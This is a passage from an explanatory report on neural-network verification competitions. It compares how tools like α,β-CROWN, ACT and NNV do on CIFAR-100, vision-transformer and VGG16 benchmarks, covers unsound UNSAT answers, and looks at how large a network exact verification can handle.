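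The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out problems that simple bounds can prove but keeps some attackable ones, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that wrongly return UNSAT. SuperSimple found as many of these as any other tool. It proved none of the properties, which was almost certain to happen because the easy proofs had already been filtered out. SuperSimple's total of 544 proofs therefore understates what bounds can do on an ordinary set of images, just as filtered benchmarks understate what PGD can do.

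Removing the problems that attacks can solve also removes the counterexamples that could show a proof to be false. On the vision transformers in 2026, ACT returned UNSAT on all 200 problems and took first place, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. A program that always returned UNSAT would have got the same score as ACT. ACT may have a better method for vision transformers, but on CIFAR-100 it proved only 35 properties, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the benchmark's makers that it may not expose unsound tools.

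Something similar happened on CIFAR-100 in 2025, when NNV came first with 190 UNSAT answers and no counterexamples. With the small tolerance for counterexamples, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV's statistical method for large networks is a likely cause of the wrong answers.

### How large a network exact tools can handle

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, with a time limit that averaged 20 minutes per property. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. In 2016, DLV could examine only a small part of one layer of the same network.

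However, the properties vary in difficulty, from those that let one pixel change to those that let every pixel change, so 18 proofs don't mean that α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for every VGG16 image and every useful size of perturbation. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems undecided on the two vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which have at most 1.8 million.

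Attacks have handled networks with more inputs than proofs have. One aerospace benchmark has a network with 1.2 million inputs, and several tools found counterexamples for all six of its problems. Since every problem had a counterexample, the benchmark doesn't show whether a proof is possible with that many inputs.

Kaulen's tests of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust give a better measure of current limits. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The results below are for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers that resist changes of up to 2/255 per colour value.

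| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved correct and robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

Exact methods now reach far more useful networks than in 2017, when Tjeng and colleagues' largest network misclassified 73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. But the wider network, which is more accurate, has a lower share of proofs, and timeouts alone could account for the gap. Over all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out. Kaulen put some of these queries into a new benchmark for 2026, whose 60 problems were chosen to include many slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, 11 of them by finding counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, but no proofs.

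Large language models are still outside this range. safeNLP concerns sentences, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the classifier that takes those numbers as input, which has about 4,000 parameters.
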